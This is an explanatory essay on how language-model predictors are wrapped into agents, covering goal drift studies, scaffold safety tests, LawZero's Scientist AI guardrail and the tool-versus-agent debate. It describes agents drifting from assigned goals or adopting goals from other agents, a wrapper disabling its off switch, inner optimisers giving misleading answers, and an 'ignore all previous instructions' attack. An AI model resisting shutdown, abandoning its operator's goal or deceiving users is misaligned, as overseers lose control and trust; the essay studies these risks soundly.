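Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short, unsigned articles. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where they conflicted. After training a small network to predict the articles, he could identify the type of author from its internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy, which is about the best possible. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, a perfect reasoner would be right 97.9 per cent of the time, because a few authors who believe both sets begin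 with five statements from the same one. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89 per cent of the articles it produced were of that type.

The network can continue an article by any of the three types, depending on the opening. Neither set of statements represents a belief of the network as a whole.

Prompts have the same effect on large models. Andreas describes a test of questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. A large model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20 per cent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the model must already have had some of the right answers and given them only when the writer implied by the prompt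 would have done so.

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) adds that the model resembles an improviser who could still be playing any of several characters, rather than an actor with a script who sticks to one character chosen in advance. Each new line rules some characters out. A sentence that states a goal therefore makes some characters much more likely, but later text can change which ones are likely.

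### One cycle of reasoning and acting

To turn such a model into an agent, a wrapper has to carry out some of what it writes. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced a loop of this kind that many later systems copied. One of their tests is a text game set in a house, where a typical goal is to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. One cycle might go like this:

1. The wrapper gives the model a text with two worked examples written by people, the goal, and everything that has happened so far.
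2. The model writes a thought, for example that desk lamps usually stand on desks, shelves or dressers, so the desk is a good place to start. The wrapper adds this to the text. Nothing in the house changes.
3. The model writes an action, "go to desk 1".
4. The wrapper passes the action to the game, which returns a description of what is on the desk.
5. The wrapper adds the description to the text and asks the model to continue.

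Like the Decision Transformer's wrapper, this one leaves the choice of action to the model. The objective appears in the wrapper only as words that it copies into the text. Any comparison of alternatives happens in the model's thoughts, where the model also breaks the goal into stages and tracks which ones are finished.

Yao and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without retraining it. It succeeded in 71 per cent of 134 new games with the best of six prompts. Its best result without the thoughts was 45 per cent, and a system trained on 100,000 expert examples of each type of task reached 37 per cent. On a simulated shopping site, where a goal might be to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, PaLM with thoughts succeeded 40 per cent of the time, and human experts 60 per cent.

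The thoughts may contribute less than these figures suggest. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that the method's success in the house game comes mainly from worked examples that closely resemble the task, and that changes as small as replacing words with synonyms can disrupt it. Yao and colleagues did choose their examples from the same type of task as each test. They also found that the model sometimes got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Both the dependence on similar examples and the repetition fit a system that continues the pattern of the text so far, even when that doesn't achieve the goal.

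### What a person would do and what would work best

A wrapper can want either of two things from the model:

```
Imitation:     P(a | history, the person acting wants G)
Optimisation:  argmax_a  P(G | history, do(a))
```

Estimating the probability that someone with goal G would take action a is different from finding the action most likely to bring G about. The two pick out the same action if the person always does what works best.

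Suppose a model has read about hobby growers who all wanted to save their seedlings on frosty nights. The survival rates are the same as before: 96 per cent with the heater on and the vent shut, 70 with the heater on and the vent open, 40 with the heater off and the vent shut, and 5 with the heater off and the vent open. In the first row below, 40 per cent of growers choose the best setting, and 30, 20 and 10 per cent choose the others in that order. In the second, 60 per cent turn the heater on but leave the vent open, because they have all read that seedlings need fresh air. Another 30 per cent choose the best setting, and 10 per cent shut the vent and leave the heater off.

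| Growers' mistakes | Act as a random grower would | Take the growers' most common action | Compare the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 68% | 96% | 96% |
| Shared | 75% | 70% | 96% |

Taking the most common action removes scattered mistakes but makes a shared one universal.

Asking a base model which setting is best may not help, because it predicts what a person would write, and these growers would recommend the open vent. The wrapper does better if it asks what happened to the seedlings under each setting and compares the answers itself, since growers with bad habits may still report their losses accurately. Reinforcement learning that rewards results can also move a model from imitating towards optimising.

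Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, measured how well models can play chess by imitating people. They trained the models to predict the next character in the written moves of Lichess games between people below a certain rating. The models received no ratings, board or rules.

How well these models play depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move as often as the model expects people to play it. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied each move, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of the players, because its expected score is the average of theirs.

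At a temperature of 0.001, the result was different:

| Highest-rated player in the training games | Model's approximate rating |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1500 |
| 1300 | 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than the players |

At the low temperature, the model's choice of move is in effect a vote among the players it was trained on. If one weak player overlooks a threat to the queen and another misjudges an exchange, most of the others will still have found a sensible move in each position. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position, but by much more in a few positions, where a blunder would have lost the game.

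Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because stronger players' moves are less varied, which leaves less for a vote to correct. They stress that their result shows a model removing errors and is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. The best performance a model can reach this way depends on the people whose moves go into the vote. A prompt can raise that limit by describing a better player, as Professor Smith did for truthful answers, but only if the training text contains enough by people of that kind. Describing someone far better than anyone who has ever written is like asking a return-conditioned model for a higher return than any in its data.

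### How fully models use their abilities

Even a capable model may not try very hard at the goal in its prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability with

```
goal-directedness  =  (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)
```

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, chosen from up to five. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. To find out what the model could achieve, the experimenters first ask it only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulate choosing two blocks using estimates with errors of the same size. The score is the model's actual improvement over random towers divided by the simulated improvement. If random towers average 15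 cm, simulated towers 17 cm and the model's real towers 16.5 cm, the model scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its real towers are as tall on average as the simulated ones.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its score, but the score was still far below what the model could have achieved.

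The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the model as well as the task. Longer texts don't explain the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation than when they organised the task themselves. A wrapper can therefore recover some of the lost ability by asking for one step at a time, although it then does more of the planning.

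The experiments date from March and April 2025, and newer models may well score higher. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, because these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model moving across a grid towards a target, and looks for the goal in the model's internal states. The experimenters could use these states to recover a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. After the model had reasoned in writing, its states contained less information about the map and more about the next move. The paper argues that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell what an agent is pursuing.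 For example, an agent that walks into a wall may have the wrong goal or just a poor map.

### Drift from the assigned goal

The greenhouse wrapper's objective is written in code, so nothing that happens during the night can change it. But in a prompted loop, the objective is a sentence at the top of a text that keeps growing.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured how far agents drift from the goal in their prompt over time. Each agent manages an imaginary investment fund and is told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owns. The simulation makes the two goals conflict. Each quarter the agent receives prices and buys or sells shares. In some runs it also receives news articles and emails that favour the other goal but don't order a change. The drift score compares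 these runs with runs without such messages. If an agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into shares that fit its goal without the messages, and 60 per cent with them, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted to some extent. Calling the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" in the instructions greatly reduced the effect of the emails. This helped less in a harder version, where the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, although it was slightly slow to sell the old ones.

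To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instruction wasn't the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense. Agents strayed more as the number of nonsense replies increased. The researchers conclude that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

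We would expect this copying if the model infers what kind of author wrote the text and continues as that author would. Sixteen quarters of buying oil shares are strong evidence that the author buys oil shares, and one sentence about emissions may not outweigh them. The self-delusion in the slot-machine experiment arose in a similar way, because the model treated its own past actions as evidence, though about the machines rather than about its own character.

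Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models except GPT-4o mini, which was kept for comparison, continued to pursue profit through 30 quarters of pressure, with only minor fluctuations. But when they took over a fund from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and could read its history, several continued in the wrong direction. In the hardest version, which included 32 quarters of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept the shares they had inherited.

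In another test, the experimenters rewrote the original instruction halfway through without announcing the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing the old goal, but it usually switched to the new one if it reasoned in writing first. In both cases, the new instruction was visible at the top of the text.

Agents may also take a goal from someone other than the person who set them up. When Menon and colleagues added a user message asking for lower emissions after the profit instruction, GPT-5.1 kept to the original instruction in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, hundreds of agents adopted a goal that, according to Levine, came from another AI agent, not a human.

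*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats drift as a problem that current wrappers haven't solved. Many wrappers make a plan at the start and check the result at the end, but the agent can depart from the plan, and the final check may come after a lot of wasted work. Drift is hard to catch earlier because each action looks reasonable by itself. The paper's method trains a second language model agent to keep track of the goal, watch the first agent, and correct it as it works.

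### What training as an assistant changes

A base model has no obvious reason to predict one character's actions less carefully than another's. But its skill still varies with the goal, because people have written far more about keeping seedlings alive than about secretly killing them. A grower with whitefly may therefore get worse advice even if the model has no preference about her crop.

Most agents run on assistants, which developers train further to be helpful, honest and harmless. This training makes them worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained on human feedback consistently did worse at this than their base models, and that retraining them on prediction didn't fully restore the ability. The result is about ordinary text, so it doesn't show that assistants are also worse at forecasting the effects of actions.

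Training also gives models dispositions apart from the stated goal. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Arike and colleagues noticed that their emails worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness or concern about harm, for example by describing the pensioners who would benefit from higher profits, and less well when they made blunt demands.

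Arike and colleagues also ran the fund experiment with the two goals swapped, which gives a rough test of neutrality. With the plain instruction, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A neutral system under equal pressure would drift about equally from both goals. But the pressure may not have been equal, because the two sets of emails were worded differently, so they can't tell whether the emails or the models' preferences caused the difference.

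Models refuse to pursue some goals. How much this limits a wrapper depends on what it asks the model. An assistant that refused to help destroy a crop would probably still estimate how likely seedlings are to survive a frosty night with the heater off and the vent open, because careful growers ask that too. A wrapper that asks only for such forecasts and picks the settings with the lowest chance of survival never has to mention its objective. Refusals are also less dependable than they look in conversation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites earlier tests in which leading models were unexpectedly willing to carry out openly malicious tasks as agents.

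Gringras measured how wrapping a model in a scaffold changes its behaviour on safety tests. He tested six models for social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers in total.

| Scaffold | Change in share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| ReAct loop | −0.8 points |
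| Several agents working together | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce, which splits the question among workers and combines their answers | −7.3 points |

The drop of 7.3 points means about one more unsafe answer in 14. Much of the drop may have little to do with the models' values. When the map-reduce scaffold splits a multiple-choice question, it usually drops the answer options, so the workers answer it as an open question. Changing the format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because a program marks multiple-choice answers and another language model marks open ones.

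The averages also don't show how much the models differed. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each combination of model and scaffold separately. He used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software. The map-reduce result holds without that model, but he asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model. The tests cover answers to questions, so they don't measure how a scaffold changes what a model does once it can take actions.

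## Whether the predictor stays neutral inside the agent

Even if a predictor is accurate, honest and goal-neutral, a scaffold can make the system dangerous without changing any of the predictor's answers.

Suppose the grower goes away for January and leaves the greenhouse system in charge of the crop. It can now send commands to all the wiring on the property. There is a 10 per cent chance that her brother, who looks in on the house, switches the system off and forgets to turn it back on. If he does, the crop has a 20 per cent chance of surviving the month. If the system keeps running, the chance is 90 per cent, or 97 per cent if it also draws on the neighbour's electricity on the coldest nights.

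The table compares three plans for a wrapper that tries to save the crop and for one that tries to kill it by leaving the vent open. The open vent kills the crop 95 per cent of the time if the system stays on.

| Plan | Chance of saving the crop | Chance of killing the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.830 | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935 |
| Disable the off switch | **0.900** | **0.950** |
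| Use the neighbour's electricity | 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.893 | 0.935 |

Both wrappers disable the off switch, although no part of either system has a preference for staying on. The predictor gives correct probabilities, the objective refers only to the crop, and the choice rule picks the largest number. If the brother never visited, disabling the switch would gain nothing.

*Instrumental goals* are goals that a system pursues because they help with something else. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), says that staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any other goal. He is writing about agents that learned from human text and from rewards, but such goals can arise in the greenhouse example without either. Some objectives are exceptions. The neighbour's electricity doesn't help to kill the crop, and preventing a shutdown doesn't help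 a wrapper minimise energy use.

As with the painted lens, a more accurate predictor would not help.

Neutrality is still useful because it lets the wrapper rely on the predictor's answers to further questions. Before acting, the wrapper could query the predictor about whether a plan would stop people from switching the system off, and reject any plan that probably would. This check fails if the predictor has its own goal and skews its answers to serve that goal.

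### How LawZero tries to keep the predictor neutral

LawZero's Scientist AI is the most complete attempt so far to build a predictor without unintended goals. Bengio traces these goals in current models to both stages of training. The models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and then developers reward them for getting results or winning approval. Scientist AI changes the data, the training signal and the treatment of released answers.

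A program first rewrites the training data as two kinds of records. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and mathematical proofs count as facts. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Bengio gives the example of a Flat Earth Society page from 2025 claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record shows only that the society made the claim. The claim itself is a separate hypothesis, which should get a probability close to zero.

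This changes the effect of repetition. A model that imitates the hobby growers will repeat their shared advice to leave the vent open. But if the growers would give that advice whether or not it was sound, a thousand posts are no better evidence than the article they all read, and a few measurements can outweigh them. As Fornasiere and colleagues explain, from an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat, the predictor would mainly learn about the people who make them. LawZero expects the same treatment to weaken attacks such as "ignore all previous instructions", because the predictor treats the phrase as a record that somebody wrote it.

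Most records will be claims, so the predictor needs a way to learn about the facts behind them. When it explains why someone made a claim, it must consider the claim's truth as one possible cause. Bengio's 2026 paper assumes that factual explanations will do well because a single fact can account for what many people say, and it says developers should test this assumption. The paper also sets requirements for the rewriting program but doesn't supply an algorithm.

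The change to the training signal is called *consequence-invariance*, and it means that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. To avoid this incentive, developers train the predictor on a fixed set of records. They are also not allowed to choose between saved versions by how accurate they were after release, since this would favour versions that made their own forecasts come true. They can, however, add what happened after release to the data for a later training run. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, as long as nobody selects it for having those effects.

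The paper also gives a mathematical version, which it illustrates with a marker that moves along a line one step at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast of a step to the right, provided the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range comes true, so accuracy leaves the choice open. A predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting more steps to the right whenever the marker is left of 5, and more to the left whenever it is right of 5. But left and right are mirror images in this example, and consequence-invariance requires the predictor to treat them alike:

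```
bias(−z)  =  −bias(z),   where bias(z) = forecast of a step right from position z − 1/2
```

To steer to 5, the predictor would need to push right from both 3 and −3, which breaks the rule. Steering to 0 doesn't break it, because 0 is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap and adds that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, which it doesn't analyse.

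The third change, which also deals with self-fulfilling forecasts, is to treat each released answer as an intervention. Publishing a forecast that a bank will fail may change what happens next week, but it isn't evidence about last week's accounts. If no forecast would come true once published, the code around the predictor can release the one that would be least wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately estimating what would follow from answers the system might have given is still an open problem.

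The predictor also serves as a *guardrail* on its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding code queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk too much. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it will, but then estimates a 30 per cent chance of harm from releasing that figure, so the code withholds the answer.

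### The bound on dangerous predictors

The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the data. No real training run will reach it exactly, so safety depends on what errors remain. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. Its main theorem is

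```
P(training yields a dangerous predictor)  ≤  C_bad · R_shell
```

We sort networks with random starting weights into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the share of dangerous networks in the worst band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band.

In every band, the dangerous share is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell. Every trained predictor falls into some band, so the same limit holds overall. For example, suppose one network in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes such networks at most a thousand times as common. The chance of getting one is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the limit would be 100%, which guarantees nothing.

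So the theorem is useful only if both numbers are small, and the paper says that nobody can compute either one directly.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. If harming each user takes 100 wrongly approved replies, the predictor has to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one network in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of networks that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. According to the paper, this is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

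But if the errors are not independent, the dangerous share could be much larger. Suppose one network in 100 underestimates slow psychological harm in general. That single fault could produce all 10,000 errors, so the dangerous share would be about one in 100. Ignorance can also make a network dangerous. A network that answers "one half" to every question gives the same risk with and without a reply, so a guardrail that checks only the difference would approve everything the chatbot writes. The paper requires training to include safety questions, which should correct a fault this crude. It also acknowledges that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors lie in directions where the training measure hardly changes.

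The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous networks. The lack of such a signal makes a large C_bad less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training responds to other features of a network, such as how its errors change as the weights change. Those features might happen to be more common in dangerous networks.

The theorem also defines "dangerous" using the posterior's probabilities of harm. If the data contain no hint that a chemical is poisonous, a predictor that ignores the poison doesn't count as dangerous. The safety case further assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a series of answers, even though many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

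Developers could try to refute the claim that R_shell is small by searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute it, but finding none would not prove safety. Predictors in this band are also hard to sample, because a network with random weights almost never has errors as small as a trained one's. For readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad, the paper offers a simpler result: as computing power grows, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses it. This result does not show that the predictor is safe at any particular stage of training.

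### What the predictor might hide

In the vault example, a reporter could give the answer a person would believe instead of the true one. Scientist AI expresses these two answers as separate sentences. "The guard said that the diamond is still there" is a communication act, while "The diamond is still there" is a statement about the vault. A user can ask for the probability of either.

The separate sentence helps only if the predictor connects it to the diamond. For that connection, the paper relies on the same words appearing in many contexts, including measurements, translations and contradictory claims, so that a wrong meaning would fit the evidence badly. It also adds a component called the *Explainer*, which proposes statements that might account for an answer. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the answer can then be an average over these explanations. Training penalises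 an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion, because the probabilities will be inconsistent.

The paper says this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network might still contain knowledge that it can't express in words. But the paper argues that the safety bound doesn't need a full solution, since hidden knowledge leads to serious harm only if it produces a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and the bound already covers such patterns.

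The paper gives much the same reply to a concern it attributes to Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019). A network trained only for accuracy might develop an *inner optimiser*, a process inside it that searches for outputs that serve some goal. Such a process could answer most questions accurately but give misleading answers to those that affected its goal. According to the paper, it doesn't matter whether wrong answers come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary error, because sustained harm requires the same rare pattern either way.

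This is true of the theorem, but it makes the assumption of rarity harder to accept. An inner optimiser is a single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors, much like the general blindness to psychological harm. Whether such predictors are rare depends on how often training for accuracy produces internal search with its own goal, and the theorem does not include an estimate of that frequency. Internal search may well help prediction, since a system that can find good chess moves can more easily forecast a player's move.

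The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it can't carry out plans that depend on remembering earlier answers, but it could still have a fixed bias.

### From an honest predictor to an agent

Even if the predictor is as neutral as LawZero hopes, the wrapper in January still disables the off switch. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover people misusing an honest predictor, several predictors interacting, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper leaves the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

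To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a public version that answers only factual questions and refuses questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. A second copy of the system would filter out harmful requests. These limits might not stop a wrapper, because "If the off switch is disabled, will the crop be alive on 31 January?" is a factual question about tomatoes. The answer looks harmless unless the filter also takes into account how the wrapper will use it.

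Bengio himself has described how to turn the predictor into an agent. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded on 16 April 2026, he said that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. "You can actually just produce a policy out of it by asking these questions", he explained. In the notation used earlier, the policy could be

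```
a*  =  argmax_a  P(user's goal and safety goal | history, do(a))
```

If the grower adds the safety goal "people can still switch the system off", disabling the switch scores 0. But using the neighbour's electricity still scores 0.893, so the wrapper chooses that. If she also adds "nobody else loses power", carrying on as usual scores highest, at 0.830. The predictor answers every question honestly throughout, and the wrapper's choice depends on whether the grower thought to protect the neighbour's power.

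Combining the two goals in one probability also lets the wrapper trade one against the other. Suppose a plan gives the crop a 95 per cent chance of survival but has an independent 10 per cent chance of starting a fire. Its probability of achieving both goals is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which beats carrying on as usual. A separate guardrail that rejects any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of fire would rule it out, however good it was for the crop.

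In the interview, Bengio said he was working on an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of safety guarantees. It would reuse the mathematics behind the predictor and modify the predictor's training. LawZero's July paper doesn't include this design, but it warns that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that consequence-invariance is meant to remove. An agent would therefore have to keep its goals in the surrounding code. The predictor could use search results or other tool output, but only as evidence for the current question. If a learned component chose which tools to call, its training would have to reward more accurate predictions, not effects on the world.

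The nearer-term use is to check the actions of agents that other companies build. The predictor needs no goals to do this, because preventing a bad action requires only a forecast of the harm it would do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch, and recommends combining the predictor's forecasts with independent verification and operational controls. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can defeat any efficient external filter, so guardrails of this kind are limited in principle.

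Bengio said in April that someone could simply remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an unintended loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. He wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

### Doubts about building it

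The predictor can learn causes from experiments that other people ran, and LawZero plans to include medical studies and replicated experiments in the data. Some critics doubt that a system can learn causes without acting, and the heater log partly supports them. Learning causes without acting will be hardest where nobody has run the right experiment.

Computing the exact posterior is also infeasible. The paper's claims about accuracy assume that the predictor gets close to it with enough data and computing power, but the paper doesn't specify how much is enough. For a real system, it proposes leaving wide margins and having the predictor withhold answers when uncertain. A wrapper that receives no answer for most unusual plans would be safer, but also much less capable than the formula for an ideal agent suggests.

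Wiblin also reports criticisms that the approach would be less technically solid in practice and that it may arrive too late, because leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replies that Scientist AI can reuse most existing techniques and data and need not cost more than current methods. But a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. The paper also rules out starting from an existing language model, except for experiments. Such experiments could show whether the new training makes a model more honest, but the argument for rarity wouldn't apply to them because it assumes that training starts from random weights.

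Wiblin also asked why AI companies weren't investing in the approach if it might produce more capable systems. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that the companies were concentrating on small improvements to keep up with their competitors. He accepted that success wasn't guaranteed, but argued that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe was enough reason to try.

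## Why tools tend to be made into agents

LawZero's Scientist AI would answer questions and leave action to people. Karnofsky proposed the same division for advanced AI in general. In his conversation with Tallinn, he wrote out the tool he had in mind as a short program, which goes roughly like this:

```
for each possible action:
    predict its outcome from the data
    score that outcome by what the user wants
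report the action with the highest score
```

Changing "report" to "carry out" in the last line turns the tool into an agent. Karnofsky thinks programmers can nearly always choose which version to run. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, can display its best answers with their scores instead of speaking one of them. He argues that since practically all existing software can run as a tool, people should expect advanced AI to work that way too.

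He prefers tools because people can test their advice in stages. Complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way. He therefore puts the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if people switch on a superintelligent agent, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people have checked its objective. With a tool, people could examine a proposed objective before any agent acted on it.

### What the last line has to do

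Yudkowsky replied that much of the difficulty lies in the reporting step. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of moves. A tool for harder problems would need a rule for selecting what to tell its user. Suppose the rule favours accurate forecasts and plans that cost little. One reader of the exchange imagined a patient asking such a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that he will die soon whatever he does. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the forecast accurate and ends the disease without any spending on treatment.

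Karnofsky's point that a tool has no reason to trick its user holds for a fixed display. The greenhouse tool can print "heater on, vent shut, 96 per cent", and the grower can check the seedlings in the morning. But a plan for a year, with a setting every ten minutes, has 52,560 entries. She would need a summary, and the program that writes it determines what she notices. It could leave out the one drawback she would have cared about, even if it isn't trying to deceive her.

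Yudkowsky also argued that a tool and an agent need mostly the same parts: an understanding of what the user wants, a world model and a way to search for plans. A fault in any of them produces bad advice as easily as bad actions. Building a tool therefore saves less safety work than Karnofsky hoped, although the user can still reject the tool's advice.

Even if developers start with tools, four separate arguments suggest that many of those tools will become agents.

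### Anyone with access can add the loop

The simplest argument is that the wrapper is easy to write, many people can query the same tool, and some of them want an agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes a definition under which a language model needs at least a prompt and tools for acting in the world to count as an agent. Anyone who can query a model can supply both. If each of 10,000 users independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of building an agent, the chance that at least one does is 99.995 per cent.

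But one user's agent doesn't turn everybody else's tools into agents, and it may be a bad one. The company that runs the model can also watch for queries that look like a loop and cut the user off, unless it has published the model for anyone to download. Karnofsky considers a programmer who launches an agent to gain power quickly. He points out that such a person is already ignoring ordinary caution, and concludes that security measures should prevent the launch. On this view, developers should control access to tools because they are easy to turn into agents, but needn't stop building them for that reason.

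According to the *planning-overhang* argument, even a clumsy agent might matter if excellent forecasting and planning tools already exist, because it can query them. If agents with broad goals had come before such tools, they would have planned badly, and people could have learned from their mistakes while the damage was small. The name comes from "hardware overhang", a stock of computers that future software could exploit. A safety technique that makes a planning tool more reliable may therefore also help future agents. It could even help them more than it helps people, because raising a planner to human level gives people little that they didn't already have.

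Speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the available planners are still weak, makes sense only if people are almost certain to build dangerous agents anyway. Otherwise, it gives up useful tools and brings the danger forward. The strategy also depends on a clumsy agent being able to make good use of a planner. As the 40-decision example showed, a simple wrapper gets excellent plans only from an oracle that already does the searching, so an overhang of pure forecasters would help a clumsy agent much less than an overhang of planners.

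### People are the slow step

The second argument is economic. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much one can gain by speeding up part of a process:

```
largest possible speed-up  =  1 / (share of the time taken by the part that stays the same)
```

If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision of a share-trading program, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the process. The pressure to remove the person also grows as the program gets faster. Suppose the greenhouse program takes nine minutes to calculate a setting and the grower takes one minute to approve it. Removing her would make the process 1.1 times as fast. If a new computer cuts the calculation to six seconds, removing her would make the process 11 times as fast.

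Branwen adds that people usually want the result. A driver wants to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute for that. His best example of a person becoming a burden is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, even players who weren't grandmasters could add a lot by choosing among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from exploiting mistakes by the human on the opposing team, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

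Having a person check a program's actions can still be worth the cost if mistakes are expensive. Suppose each check costs $2 and catches 80 per cent of serious errors, and the program makes one such error in every 1,000 actions. Checking then pays for itself if a serious error costs more than $2,500. By that measure, a check is worthwhile before a hospital changes a patient's drugs, but not for every heater setting in a small greenhouse. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents in particular fields.

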